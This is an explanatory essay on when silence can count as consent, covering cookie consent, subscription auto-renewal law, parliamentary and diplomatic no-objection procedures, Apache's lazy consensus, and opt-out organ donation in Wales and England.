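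The court held that the pre-ticked box was not valid consent. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity active consent is required* (2019) explains, the court thought no one could tell objectively whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed, because they might never have read the text beside it.

Planet49's users were not entirely passive, since they had to press a button to enter the game. In *Planet49* (2019), the court held that this was not enough, because consent has to relate specifically to the cookies, and pressing the button showed only that the user wanted to play.

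The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of someone's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32 states that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity therefore do not count as consent.

An unticked box can also misrepresent people, since some users who would have agreed will not bother to tick it. But the company then loses some advertising data, and the user can correct the mistake with one click. A user who overlooks a pre-ticked box may never learn that the company recorded their consent.

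### Subscriptions that charge until the customer cancels

A negative option is a sales term under which the seller treats a customer's failure to refuse or cancel as agreement to pay. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice asking for comments on possible new rules, distinguishes four types:

- Prenotification plans, such as book clubs, in which the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer declines
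- Continuity plans, such as deliveries of bottled water, which go on until the customer cancels
- Automatic renewals, such as a magazine subscription that starts again when its term ends
- Trials that are free or nearly free and then turn into paid subscriptions

Since 1973, the FTC has regulated prenotification plans, in which a seller ships goods unless the customer declines them. A book club, for example, has to explain its terms before anyone joins and give members at least ten days to reject a book. If a member gets less time, the club has to give credit for a returned book and cover the postage. The rule is sensible but covers little of today's market. In 2024, FTC staff estimated that only 25 sellers were subject to it.

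Online subscriptions fall mainly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. Congress passed it after a Senate investigation into companies that enrolled shoppers in membership clubs just after they bought something else. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), these companies got shoppers' card numbers from the shops, so a customer could join a club without giving it any payment details. Customers asked their banks to reverse 1.4 million such charges between 2006 and 2008.

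ROSCA bans shops from passing on card details in this way. It also imposes three duties on anyone who sells online through a negative option. For example, a streaming service that offers a month for $1 and then charges $20 a month must clearly disclose all the material terms, including the $20 price, before it takes the customer's card details. It must also get the customer's express informed consent before charging the card and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

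If the customer does nothing on day 30, the service may charge $20 because the customer expressly agreed to that charge at sign-up. Silence on day 30 only means that the customer has not withdrawn the agreement. The customer's consent therefore depends on whether they understood the terms when they signed up. In January 2026 the FTC accused the website JustAnswer of advertising access for $1 to $5 while charging up to $125 a month. According to the FTC, the monthly fee appeared in smaller type than the surrounding text, between the card number fields and the confirmation button.

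None of ROSCA's three duties requires a reminder before the first full charge, but Visa has required one since 2020 for trials and introductory offers. Rijo reports that the customer must receive a cancellation link at least seven days before the charge.

### The FTC's cancellation rule and the Amazon settlement

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a broader rule for all four types of negative option, whether the seller used the internet, the telephone or the post. The rule required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up and to let customers cancel through the same medium they had used to sign up. For example, a company that let people join online could not require them to telephone to cancel. The rule would have made ROSCA's requirement of a "simple" cancellation mechanism much more definite.

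The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, days before businesses had to comply with all of it. It did so because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis required for rules with an impact above $100 million. The court did not decide whether the FTC could require easy cancellation.

ROSCA still applied, and it lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds. The FTC had sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and because the case settled, it gives other companies only limited guidance on how easy cancelling has to be.

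The FTC did not appeal against the annulment. In March 2026 it began a new rulemaking with a request for comments, which closed on 13 April. It could then propose a rule or take no further action, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). By late November it had apparently not proposed one. It was still suing companies one at a time, most recently the payments company Toast, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026) reports that more than 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewal. New York City adopted its own cancellation rules in July, according to Bode's *click to cancel* (2026).

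Complaints to the FTC about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026). Subscriptions became more common in those years, so the increase doesn't show that sellers behaved worse. The figures also exclude people who haven't noticed they are paying.

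### How much a missing cancellation reveals

When a bank replaces a payment card, the customer usually has to give a subscription service the new details. A customer who does nothing then loses the subscription, whereas before the replacement doing nothing kept it going. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used this change in *Selling Subscriptions* to find out how many people were still paying only because they had done nothing.

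A study followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, using data from a payment card network. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement it fell by 8 points a month, and one service lost more than 30 per cent of its subscribers. Spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its previous level on the new card, which suggests that people were still using the account and had not just moved their subscriptions to another card.

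Some customers may have let a subscription lapse because entering a new card number was a nuisance, even though they still liked the service. Einav and colleagues therefore estimated two models, one in which subscribers are often inattentive and another in which they pay attention every month but find it a hassle to cancel or renew. Inertia raised the sellers' revenue by 87 per cent on average in the first model and by 120 per cent in the second. Both models fit the data, so the data can't establish which cause matters more. The researchers think inattention probably does, but call their evidence circumstantial.

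The right remedy depends on why people stay subscribed, as Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study. An easy cancellation button helps people who find it a chore to leave, but not those who have forgotten the subscription. People who have forgotten need a reminder, or a subscription that ends unless they renew it. By the study's estimate, making subscribers choose actively every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model.

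In the inattention model, the average subscriber makes an active decision in only 18 per cent of months. If a contented subscriber never cancels and a discontented one cancels in any month in which they pay attention, a month without a cancellation is certain for the first and 82 per cent likely for the second. If the subscriber was equally likely to be contented or discontented at the start of the month, a month of silence raises the chance that they are contented from 50 to about 55 per cent. A year of silence would be much better evidence if attention in each month were independent of the last, but a person who has forgotten a subscription one month has probably still forgotten it the next.

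These estimates treat the original group of subscribers as fixed, but people who expect to forget to cancel may never sign up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with 1.4 million readers who reached a European newspaper's paywall in 2018. Each reader received a randomly assigned offer of a two- or four-week trial, either free or for 99 cents. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The regular price eventually reached €34.99 a month.

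Readers who saw the automatically renewing offer were 35 per cent less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period. By 20 months after the trial, 23 per cent fewer of them had ever subscribed. Those who accepted the offer tended to stay longer at first, though they hardly used the newspaper. Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber prone to inertia who wanted to leave had an 81 to 85 per cent chance of failing to cancel in a given month, close to the estimate from the card data.

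They also estimate that most readers prone to inertia knew this about themselves, which explains why so many turned the offer down. But the unaware ones were up to five times as common among readers who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general. Automatic renewal therefore tends to select the customers whose later silence is least likely to mean they are content. The experiment covers only one newspaper, and readers had to call, write or use a contact page to cancel, so these proportions may not hold for other services.

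### Why continuing is easier than starting

Many customers still benefit from negative options. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who mentions lower transaction costs and uninterrupted service. For example, if a home insurance policy ended whenever the owner overlooked a renewal letter, a family could lose its cover just before a fire. Overlooking an advertisement for a new policy, by contrast, leaves a family no worse off.

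EU law drew this distinction explicitly for financial services sold at a distance. Under a provision that the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) inserted into an earlier directive, member states could allow contracts to renew tacitly, but a consumer's failure to reply to an unsolicited supply was not consent. This version applied until 18 June 2026, according to Better Regulation, a legal information service. Similarly, silence cannot create consent under the GDPR, but consent has no fixed expiry date once a user has given it. The user can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

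The difference is mostly justified. A subscriber has agreed in advance to what silence will mean and should know the price and how to cancel. People can also limit how many subscriptions they have to track, but not how many companies might send them goods they didn't order. Someone who has paid for and used a service for a year is also more likely to want another month of it than a stranger is to want a first one, though the card data show that payment without use is poor evidence that a subscriber wants to continue.

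An existing contract doesn't entitle a seller to add whatever it likes. On 1 January 1995, Canadian cable companies added a package of specialty channels to their customers' subscriptions and charged for it by default. The customers already had a contract and received regular bills, so they were more likely to notice the charge than a household sent an unexpected parcel, but they had not agreed to pay for the new channels. Rijo reports that Canada banned the practice in 1999.

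A free trial is harder to classify. The service continues when the trial ends, but the customer starts paying for it, and a month of free use is weak evidence that they would pay $20. ROSCA treats the first charge as part of the original agreement, which is reasonable if the customer understood and remembers it. In the newspaper experiment, some readers had trials that ended automatically. They got an email about five days beforehand and could renew with one click, so keeping the subscription was easy, and readers who had forgotten about it paid nothing more.

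## Laws and joint decisions that take effect unless someone objects

A subscriber whose magazine renews automatically has agreed beforehand that doing nothing means renewing. Members of parliaments, alliances and open-source projects have similar understandings with one another. Under their no-objection procedures, a proposal takes effect if nobody objects, and members have no duty to reply. How much one can infer from their silence depends a good deal on what objecting requires. In some procedures one email is enough, while in others the objector has to win votes in two chambers and get the president's signature.

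### Forty days in the British Parliament

Acts of Parliament give British ministers the power to make laws called statutory instruments, which form a large part of the country's law. Most follow a procedure that, according to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, does not require Parliament to approve them. Usually, the minister signs the instrument into law and then formally presents it to Parliament. Either House can annul it within 40 days, not counting time when both Houses are away. If neither does, the law treats Parliament as having consented.

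*Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) describes regulations on when a debtor has to cover the VAT on certain fees. The Ministry of Justice laid them on 18 November 2021, and they came into force on 9 December, 21 days later, the minimum under a parliamentary convention. The House of Lords debated them on 13 January 2022. Debtors could therefore have paid under the regulations before Parliament discussed them and while it could still annul them.

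Any MP can table a motion, known as a prayer, to annul an instrument, but the government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, so only it can ensure that MPs vote on the motion in time. According to the Institute for Government, MPs are likely to debate only prayers that come from the official Opposition or have a lot of support. Peers can get a debate more easily in the Lords, where the government has less control. They can also pass a motion of regret, which criticises an instrument but leaves it in force.

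In the parliamentary session of 2019–21, ministers laid 904 instruments under this version of the procedure, 65 per cent of the total. MPs tabled prayers against 13 of them and debated eight, three within the 40 days when they could still annul the instrument and five afterwards. After the 40 days, a motion can only call for the government to revoke the instrument, and nobody has tested what legal effect that would have.

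Annulments are rarer still. The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* counts six by the Commons since 1946: four in 1951, one in 1953 and the last in 1979. The Lords annulled the Greater London Authority's election rules on 22 February 2000, the only such case officials could find when answering a question recorded in Hansard (2002). The Institute for Government knows of none since. In 2016 Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that one House or the other had rejected 17 of the 170,000 statutory instruments of all kinds since 1950, or one in 10,000, according to Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*.

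These figures show little about what individual MPs thought of the other 9,999 instruments. Many instruments are technical and uncontroversial. But an MP who objects to one usually faces a government with a majority, and may never get a vote. Even a tabled prayer, which is an open objection, has no effect without a vote.

Requiring an explicit yes doesn't guarantee careful scrutiny. Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament has to approve an instrument. Vangimalla and West found that the median Commons debate on such instruments in 2019–21 lasted 20 minutes, and 37 debates took ten minutes or less. The median debate on a negative instrument lasted 70 minutes. The difference is partly a selection effect, since MPs debate negative instruments only when somebody cares about them. Still, it suggests that Parliament would use its time better if members could choose which instruments to debate,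 as Vangimalla and West recommend.

### Court rules that wait for Congress

Congress has a similar arrangement, which lawyers call "report and wait", for the rules of procedure in federal courts. Under the Rules Enabling Act of 1934, the Supreme Court writes the rules but has to report them to Congress and wait before they take effect. The Court must now report a new rule by 1 May, and the rule can take effect on 1 December at the earliest, unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

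In *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941), the Supreme Court considered what Congress's silence about such a rule meant. Hertha Sibbach had sued over injuries from an accident, and a judge used one of the new rules to order her to have a medical examination. She refused, and the judge jailed her for contempt. The Supreme Court held that the rules did not allow arrest for this refusal, but it upheld the rule on examinations. Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress's inaction indicated, at least, that it had found nothing in the rules contrary to its policy.

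Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that to infer tacit approval from Congress's inaction was "to appeal to unreality", given how Congress works and how busy it was when the rules arrived. His objection is strong here because Congress had received 86 rules at once in early 1938, and a member who disliked the one on medical examinations would have had to persuade both houses to pass a law about it.

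Congress can act quickly when a rule attracts enough attention. In November 1972 the Supreme Court adopted the first Federal Rules of Evidence, which were due to take effect on 1 July 1973. The most disputed rules concerned privileges, which determine what a witness may keep secret. The proposed rules omitted a general privilege between doctor and patient but protected government secrets broadly. They reached Congress in February 1973, as the Watergate scandal was growing. By the end of March, Congress had passed a law blocking the rules until it expressly approved them. It then enacted a rewritten version, which took effect in 1975.

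The episode gives Justice Roberts's view some support, since Congress's silence means more if it sometimes objects. But that reasoning hardly applies to a rule that nobody outside the courts has noticed. Congress also changed the default for privileges, the disputed subject, so a new rule on them now takes effect only if Congress passes an Act approving it.

### Why one chamber may not object alone

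Objecting would be easier if one house could stop a measure by itself. Congress put provisions allowing this, called legislative vetoes, into many statutes during the twentieth century. The Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. Under the immigration statute, the Attorney General reported the decision to Congress, and it would stand unless either house passed a resolution against it. In December 1975 the House of Representatives vetoed the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. It held no debate and took no recorded vote, and members had not seen the text of the resolution. (An objection can be as ill-informed as silence.)

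The Supreme Court held that the House had in effect made law, because its resolution changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, both houses must pass a bill and present it to the president for signature or veto. One house could not skip these steps, even though an earlier Congress had authorized it to.

The Court distinguished the one-house veto from the waiting period in the Rules Enabling Act, which only gives Congress time to read the rules and pass an ordinary law against them. Under both arrangements, the measure takes effect if Congress does nothing, but under a waiting period one house can't stop it alone. *Chadha* thus protected people in Chadha's position from the vote of a single chamber, but it also made Congress's silence weaker evidence that either house agrees.

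### The Congressional Review Act

Congress designed the Congressional Review Act of 1996 around this ruling. A federal agency must submit a rule to both houses before the rule can take effect. Members then have 60 days, not counting some adjournments, to introduce a resolution disapproving it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning*. For a limited time, the Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. If both houses pass it and the president signs it, the rule is void. The agency then may not issue a new rule in substantially the same form unless a later law allows it, according to the American Action Forum.

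By 11 December 2025, 42 Congressional Review Act resolutions had become law, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). President Trump signed 38 of them across his two administrations, including 22 in 2025. The total is probably higher now, since Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, reported in February that efforts to extend the Act's reach showed no sign of slowing. The resolutions of December 2025 included the first against plans for managing federal land.

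Whether a resolution succeeds depends more on who is president than on the quality of the rule. Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own administration's rules, so most successful resolutions come soon after another party wins the presidency. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed, 11 of them under President Biden in 2023 and 2024. Those rules stood even though both houses had objected in time.

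A rule's survival is therefore poor evidence that Congress supports it. The Act bars courts and agencies from inferring anything about Congress's intent from its failure to disapprove a rule. Congress thus rejected for agency rules the inference that Justice Roberts had drawn for court rules. An agency's rule takes effect because the agency already has the power to make it, and Congress's silence does not add to that power.

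### How NATO governments break silence

NATO takes decisions by consensus, without a formal vote. Michel (2024) explains that representatives can't always give their government's position at a meeting, so the Secretary General or a committee chair may circulate a written proposal with a deadline. A government that objects must notify NATO's staff in writing before then, which diplomats call breaking silence. If no government objects, the proposal counts as approved. A single objection normally sends it back to a committee for more work.

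Most of the negotiating takes place before the text circulates. Staff and governments discuss the proposal in committees, in smaller groups and between capitals, partly to find out who might object. A government should already know what is in the text when it arrives.

On 6 February 2003, as war with Iraq approached, NATO's council could not agree on when to start planning the defence of Turkey. Lord Robertson, the Secretary General, wrote to all 19 governments with a set of proposals and a deadline early the next week. He told reporters that the proposals would take effect immediately if no country objected, according to a NATO transcript (2003).

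On the morning of 10 February, France, Germany and Belgium lodged formal objections, arguing that a decision to plan would signal that war was inevitable. RFE/RL (2003) reports that Robertson called another emergency meeting the same day, the fifth on the subject, and that it failed too. Turkey requested formal consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which according to Robertson no member had done before.

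The other governments did not resolve France's objection but moved the question to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, to which France did not belong. Germany was willing to agree there, and Belgium, now alone, dropped its objection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004). The committee authorised the planning late on 16 February. The three countries' objections had delayed the decision by about a week.

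After the objections arrived, Robertson said that three countries had broken silence and "therefore, 16 countries agree". Silence doesn't quite prove agreement, however. The Congressional Research Service points out that a government may stay silent to avoid standing alone, or to keep the press from portraying it as out of step, and that the procedure works better when there is only one opponent. Belgium fits this description, since it objected alongside others and gave way when isolated. But Michel notes that moving the question to the other committee was also a face-saving compromise, so isolation may not fully explain why Belgium gave way.

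Greece shows even more clearly that silence need not mean agreement. In 1999 its government did not break silence on NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, although polls put public opposition at 95 per cent. It also stayed out of the combat missions. Michel thinks this option matters a great deal because it lets a government acquiesce in a decision it could not have voted for. This ambiguity is useful to NATO. The other allies needed to know that Greece would not block the campaign, and they could reliably infer this from its silence, whatever its ministers thought of the war.

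### Written procedures in the EU and the UN

Ministers in the Council of the EU can decide in writing on urgent matters, but the ordinary written procedure requires an actual vote. Silence is enough only in a simplified version. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), it has four uses:

- replies to questions from members of the European Parliament
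- appointments to two advisory committees
- decisions to consult another EU body where the treaties require it
- messages that carry out foreign policy over a dedicated network

For the first three, the Council normally allows three working days. On Thursday 23 July 2026, for example, its secretariat circulated a set of draft replies to members of the European Parliament, which the member states' ambassadors had examined the day before. The Council gave an email address for objections and said it would treat the texts as adopted if it received none by 16:00 on Monday 27 July (Council of the European Union's *Simplified written procedure* (2026)).

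The Council therefore limits approval by silence to matters that are mostly minor or that the ambassadors have already examined. Its presidency also uses the method informally, with shorter deadlines. On 25 May 2021 it gave national delegations until 17:00 the next day to object to draft conclusions on climate change, Agence Europe reported. If no one objected, the draft would only go on to the ambassadors, so a delegation that missed the deadline would still have had another chance to object.

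The UN General Assembly began adopting decisions by silence because of the pandemic. Its 193 members normally decide in meetings, by majority vote if they can't agree. *Decision 74/544* (UN General Assembly, 2020) allowed the Assembly's president to circulate draft decisions for at least 72 hours whenever a meeting was not practicable. If no member objected by the deadline, the draft counted as adopted. The three days gave ambassadors time to consult their governments, according to Global Policy Forum (2020).

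The Assembly adopted this arrangement by silence too. The president sent out the proposal on 24 March 2020, the deadline passed at noon on 27 March, and the decision took effect a minute later, according to his letter to members (UN General Assembly (2020)). This was slightly circular, since no earlier decision had established that the Assembly could adopt anything by silence. But any member could have stopped it with a short message, and the members later extended the arrangement. In September, once they could meet again, they formally took note of the decisions they had adopted by silence since March.

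The arrangement also gave each country more power than it has in the Assembly hall, where a majority can outvote it. In June the president circulated a draft that would have let the Assembly vote without meeting, with a deadline of 10 a.m. on 19 June for objections. At least one member objected (UN General Assembly, 2020). A government that expected to lose votes had a reason to object, although this may not have been the motive. When one objection can block a text, silence is better evidence that every member can accept it, but a small minority can also block what most members want.

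### Lazy consensus at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation supports hundreds of open-source projects run by volunteers. The projects make many decisions by lazy consensus, which the foundation defines as an announcement that "silence gives assent". For example, someone who has fixed a bug might write to the project's mailing list that they will add the fix in three days unless anyone objects. The usual period is 72 hours, because contributors are busy and live in different time zones. Apache OpenOffice, one of the projects, advises a longer period over a weekend.

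Other decisions need explicit votes. At least three members of a project's management committee must vote for a new release, with more votes in favour than against. Even the person managing the release has to vote, since Apache doesn't assume that they are in favour. Projects also vote on who gets the right to change the code. For code changes, some projects apply a stricter policy called review-then-commit, which requires three votes in favour and none against and doesn't allow lazy consensus.

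An objection to a code change is a veto that nobody can override, but it only counts if the objector gives a technical reason, such as a security problem. This rule prevents capricious objections, though it also means that someone with a vague worry has to find a technical reason for it before they can stop a change.

bimargulies (2010), in *How Apache Projects Use Consensus*, explains the division by whether a decision is easy to reverse. Apache projects keep their code in version control, software that stores every earlier state of the files. If someone objects a week after a change, the author can restore the old version, and the main cost is the lost work. Once a project has published a release, people install it on their own machines, and the project can't take those copies back.

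Some projects go further and let members make routine changes first, then remove them if anyone objects. The Apache Software Foundation calls version control a "time machine" and tells contributors to rely on lazy consensus only if they are prepared to undo their work. The deadline for objecting then matters less, because a late objection can still reverse the change. Undoing a change gets harder as other people build on it, so Apache asks members to watch what is happening and object early.

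### What makes silence informative

The table compares these procedures by what a single objector can achieve.

| Procedure | Who can object | Usual period | Effect of one objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK negative instrument | Any MP or peer | 40 days | None, unless one House votes to annul |
| Congressional Review Act | Any member of Congress | 60 days to introduce a resolution | None, unless both houses pass the resolution and it becomes law |
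| NATO silence procedure | Each member government | Set by the chair | The text normally returns to a committee |
| EU Council silence procedure | Each member government | Normally three working days | The text is not adopted by silence |
| UN General Assembly, 2020 | Each member state | At least 72 hours | The text is not adopted by silence |
| Apache lazy consensus | Members of the project | Usually 72 hours | The change waits, or its author removes it |

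In the last four, an unhappy member can stop the text with one message, so someone who strongly objects is much less likely to stay silent. Silence in the diplomatic procedures is also better evidence of consent because there are few members, and the chair knows who they are and how to reach them. The text is final, so members know what their silence will approve. It also goes directly to each government, which employs people to read such messages. Silence on Apache's mailing lists is weaker evidence, because a contributor may have stopped reading them without anyone noticing.

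Critics of these procedures argue that people also stay silent because they are overloaded or afraid of objecting alone. A small embassy may receive more drafts than it can study. Contributors with day jobs may miss a 72-hour notice that full-time developers see within minutes. MEDLab's *Lazy consensus*, a short guide to the method, lists as one of the method's weaknesses that it privileges some participants' voices over others. Another guide from the Apache Software Foundation warns against mistaking silence for agreement, because silence "may hide confusion or apathy", and advises projects to actively invite feedback.

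Fear of isolation can hide opposition even when several governments share it. Suppose three of NATO's 19 governments in 2003 had disliked a text, and each had an even chance of objecting regardless of the others. All three would have stayed silent only one time in eight. But if each would object only after another had done so, none would ever object, however many of them there were, and the result would look the same as if all 19 were content.

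Defenders can reply that governments in these bodies can object easily and with few consequences. Breaking silence usually only sends the text back for more discussion, and NATO traditionally doesn't name the government that objected, though this protection is limited, since the names leaked within days in 2003. The members have also accepted the procedure and know what their silence will do, so the result can bind them even if some never read the text. An overloaded embassy can still gain time by sending a one-line objection, which is easier than studying the draft.

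This reply is convincing for members, who can object and who share in making the rules, but weaker for people outside the group. A debtor charged a fee under an unread British regulation never had a chance to object, and neither did the people living in the places NATO bombed in 1999. For them, it matters more whether somebody examined the decision than whether the members were entitled to make it by saying nothing.

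## Opt-out organ donation and what deemed consent changed

Unlike a NATO government that stays silent on a text it has seen, people covered by opt-out organ donation may never have thought about what their silence permits. Under the British version, called deemed consent, the law treats most adults who die without having made a decision about donation as having agreed to it. Nobody has to ask them beforehand, and they can decide at any time before they die.

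### The rule in Wales and England

Wales has had deemed consent since 1 December 2015, under the *Human Transplantation (Wales) Act 2013*, and England since 20 May 2020, under the *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*. Both laws cover adults who had lived in the country for at least 12 months before they died, except those who, for a significant period before death, lacked the capacity to understand the rule. The Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023), which guides hospital staff in England, takes a significant period to be 12 months. The code also excludes prisoners, because they do not live in prison voluntarily. Some novel transplants still need express consent.

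People can opt in or out on the NHS Organ Donor Register or by telling a relative or friend, and either decision replaces deemed consent. They can also appoint a representative to decide after their death, though only 136 people in England had done so by January 2026, according to Jansen, Wind and colleagues' *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (2026). If nobody can reach the representative in time, Welsh law requires consent from someone close to the dead person, while in England the hospital may rely on deemed consent.

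Suppose a man dies in intensive care in Leeds without having recorded a decision about organ donation. A specialist nurse checks the register, explains to his family that the law allows donation, and asks what they know about his views. Deemed consent fails if someone close to him provides information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that he would not have consented. If his wife remembers him saying last year that he wanted to be buried whole, the donation must not go ahead. If she says only that she cannot bear the thought of the operation, the consent remains legally valid because she has described her own wishes rather than his.

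In practice, her objection will usually prevent the donation too. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs the register, states that donation under deemed consent can only go ahead with the family's support. The law doesn't give relatives this veto, but the Human Tissue Authority stresses that consent only makes a donation lawful and doesn't oblige anyone to carry it out. Staff should not proceed where the risk to public confidence might outweigh the benefit. Doctors also need the family's account of the dead person's medical and social history to protect the organ recipients.

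If the nurse can't find any family, a donation based on deemed consent should not go ahead, because of a commitment given in Parliament while it was considering the English law. A donation the person had expressly agreed to could still go ahead. McLaughlin and Mays (2024) write in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* that families are no longer the decision-makers under the Act. But Jansen and colleagues report that many families in the official evaluation thought they were. In practice, hospitals largely treat families as the decision-makers.

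### What the default studies measured

The best-known argument for opt-out laws comes from *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, a 2003 article by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. It reports an experiment and a comparison of countries, which support different conclusions.

In the online experiment, 161 people said whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they opted in, and 42 per cent agreed to donate. For a second group, residents were donors unless they opted out, and 82 per cent stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 per cent chose to donate. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the difference. The opt-in default seems to have lowered agreement, since the other two groups had similar rates. But the question was hypothetical, and no families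 were involved.

Johnson and Goldstein calculated an "effective consent" rate for European countries, which ranged from 4 to 28 per cent in opt-in countries and from 86 to nearly 100 per cent in opt-out countries. In the opt-out countries, they counted everyone who had not opted out as consenting. Austria's rate of 99.98 per cent therefore means that hardly any Austrians had registered an objection, not that nearly all of them wanted to donate. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins quotes a popular account by Dan Ariely that says the chart of these rates shows how many people are willing to donate.

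Johnson and Goldstein also examined actual donations between 1991 and 2001. After adjusting for factors such as religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. The gap of nearly 60 percentage points in effective consent corresponded to about 16 per cent more donors.

### Why most registered people never become donors

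Few people die in circumstances that allow organ donation. By March 2025, 22.9 million people in England had opted in, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025). In the calendar year 2025, an audit of intensive care units and emergency departments covered 27,865 deaths and identified 5,714 potential donors. In England, 1,207 people became donors after death that year.

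Doctors rule out some potential donors on medical grounds before anyone approaches the family, and some donations do not go ahead even after the family agrees. In the UK in 2024/25, when families had agreed, 93 per cent of donations after brain death went ahead, but only 73 per cent of those after the heart had stopped, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual PDA report* (2025). A new default on the register does not change these medical limits, so it can increase the number of donors only if it leads families to agree more often or hospitals to organise donation better.

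### What happened when countries switched

Comparisons between countries have produced conflicting results. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, a panel study of data from 2000 to 2012, linked opt-out laws to more deceased donors and more kidney and liver transplants overall, but fewer living donors. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* reports that another comparison, by Arshad and colleagues, found no advantage in transplant rates for opt-out systems.

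In such comparisons, the effect of a well-run transplant service can look like the effect of a law. Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England, although the two countries have similar consent laws. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* lists intensive care capacity, transplant services, public knowledge and religious beliefs among the other influences, and describes their relative importance as unclear.

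Comparing the same country before and after it switches to opt-out removes the differences between countries that stay constant over time. Dallacker and colleagues did this in 2024 for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and found no overall increase in donation after death. But studies of this kind mostly test a weak version of the rule. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* examines six countries that switched, and all six at first let relatives override presumed consent, so they provide little evidence about a law that excludes the family.

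Wales looked more promising in its early years. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation system in Wales* reports that 61 per cent of 205 potential cases in the first 18 months ended in consent, significantly more than in the three years before the change. But the rate had dipped to 45.8 per cent just before the change, so some recovery was likely anyway. The consent rate in the rest of the UK also rose, from 58.6 to 63.1 per cent, mostly without a new law.

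A longer comparison favours Wales more clearly. Between 2015 and 2018, donors rose from 18.0 to 28.9 per million people in Wales and from 20.0 to 24.3 in England, which still had an opt-in law. *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*, an earlier article that shares some authors with the 2026 study, reports that the chance of consent in Wales was double that in England, presumably meaning the odds, since England's consent rate was already about two thirds. However, *Perceptions and experiences of healthcare professionals* says that Wales has yet to show a significant increase over its old system.

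The Welsh figures don't show the effect of the default alone, because the Act also requires ministers to run a public campaign at least once a year and make sure that health boards have the specialist skills needed for donation. Either could have led more families to agree. By 2024/25 the consent rate was 57.2 per cent in Wales and 58.6 per cent in England. Deemed consent did not keep the Welsh rate from falling as part of a general decline, but the comparison doesn't show that the Welsh law had stopped working, since England had deemed consent by then too. The number of deceased donors in Welsh hospitals, however, rose from 54 in 2021/22 to 75 in 2025/26, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026).

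*Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* reports that supporters of England's switch to deemed consent had suggested it could save 700 lives a year. But England's family consent rate fell from 69 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2025. Jansen and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant fall in consent as a share of all potential donors, from 37.0 per cent in 2017–19 to 35.6 per cent in 2022–25. They left out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The number of deceased donors in England fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025.

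The pandemic began just before the law took effect, and its influence lasted beyond 2021. Public opinion of the NHS worsened sharply, and a preliminary analysis found that family consent fell along with it. This is weak evidence that worsening opinion lowered consent, since two things that decline over the same years will usually be correlated. The official evaluation concluded that deemed consent was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent.

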